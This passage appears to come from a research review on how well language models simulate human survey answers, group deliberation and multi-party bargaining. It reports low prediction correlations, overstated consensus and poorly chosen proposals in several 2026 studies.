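The second term corrects the model's average error. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model. For a bargain, the "answer" could be a person's log gain from a proposed lottery. The method can reduce the number of interviews by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and real answers. Across 12 behavioural experiments, the median correlation was 0.028, which would save less than one interview in 1,000. The highest was 0.26, which would save about 67 in 1,000. In another test, newer models and richer personal information did not reliably increase the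 reduction. The correction applies only to averages, so it does not help to find the worst-off person.

Letting the models negotiate adds errors. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave models the initial answers of people in 100 real discussion groups. The simulated groups reached consensus 34–44 percentage points more often than the human ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared models with a 2017 Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. Although the models had the records of real respondents, they failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions and gave too little weight to arguments from peers.

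*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models in two-party negotiations over several issues reached agreement 96% of the time, but only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal. On average, the models left about a fifth of the available joint value unclaimed.

With three parties and a veto for each, models also missed most of the agreements that would have helped everyone. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports 60 games in which one model played all three representatives. Two of the four available plans benefited everyone, so a random proposal would have helped everyone about half the time, but the proposing model chose one of those plans in only six games. When it could see how many groups gained from each plan, it chose one in 31 games. The voting models accepted every proposal that helped everyone and rejected every one that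 would have made their group worse off, so the failures came from the proposals. If a simulation already has estimates of everyone's gains, it is therefore safer to calculate the bargaining outcome directly than to let the models negotiate it.
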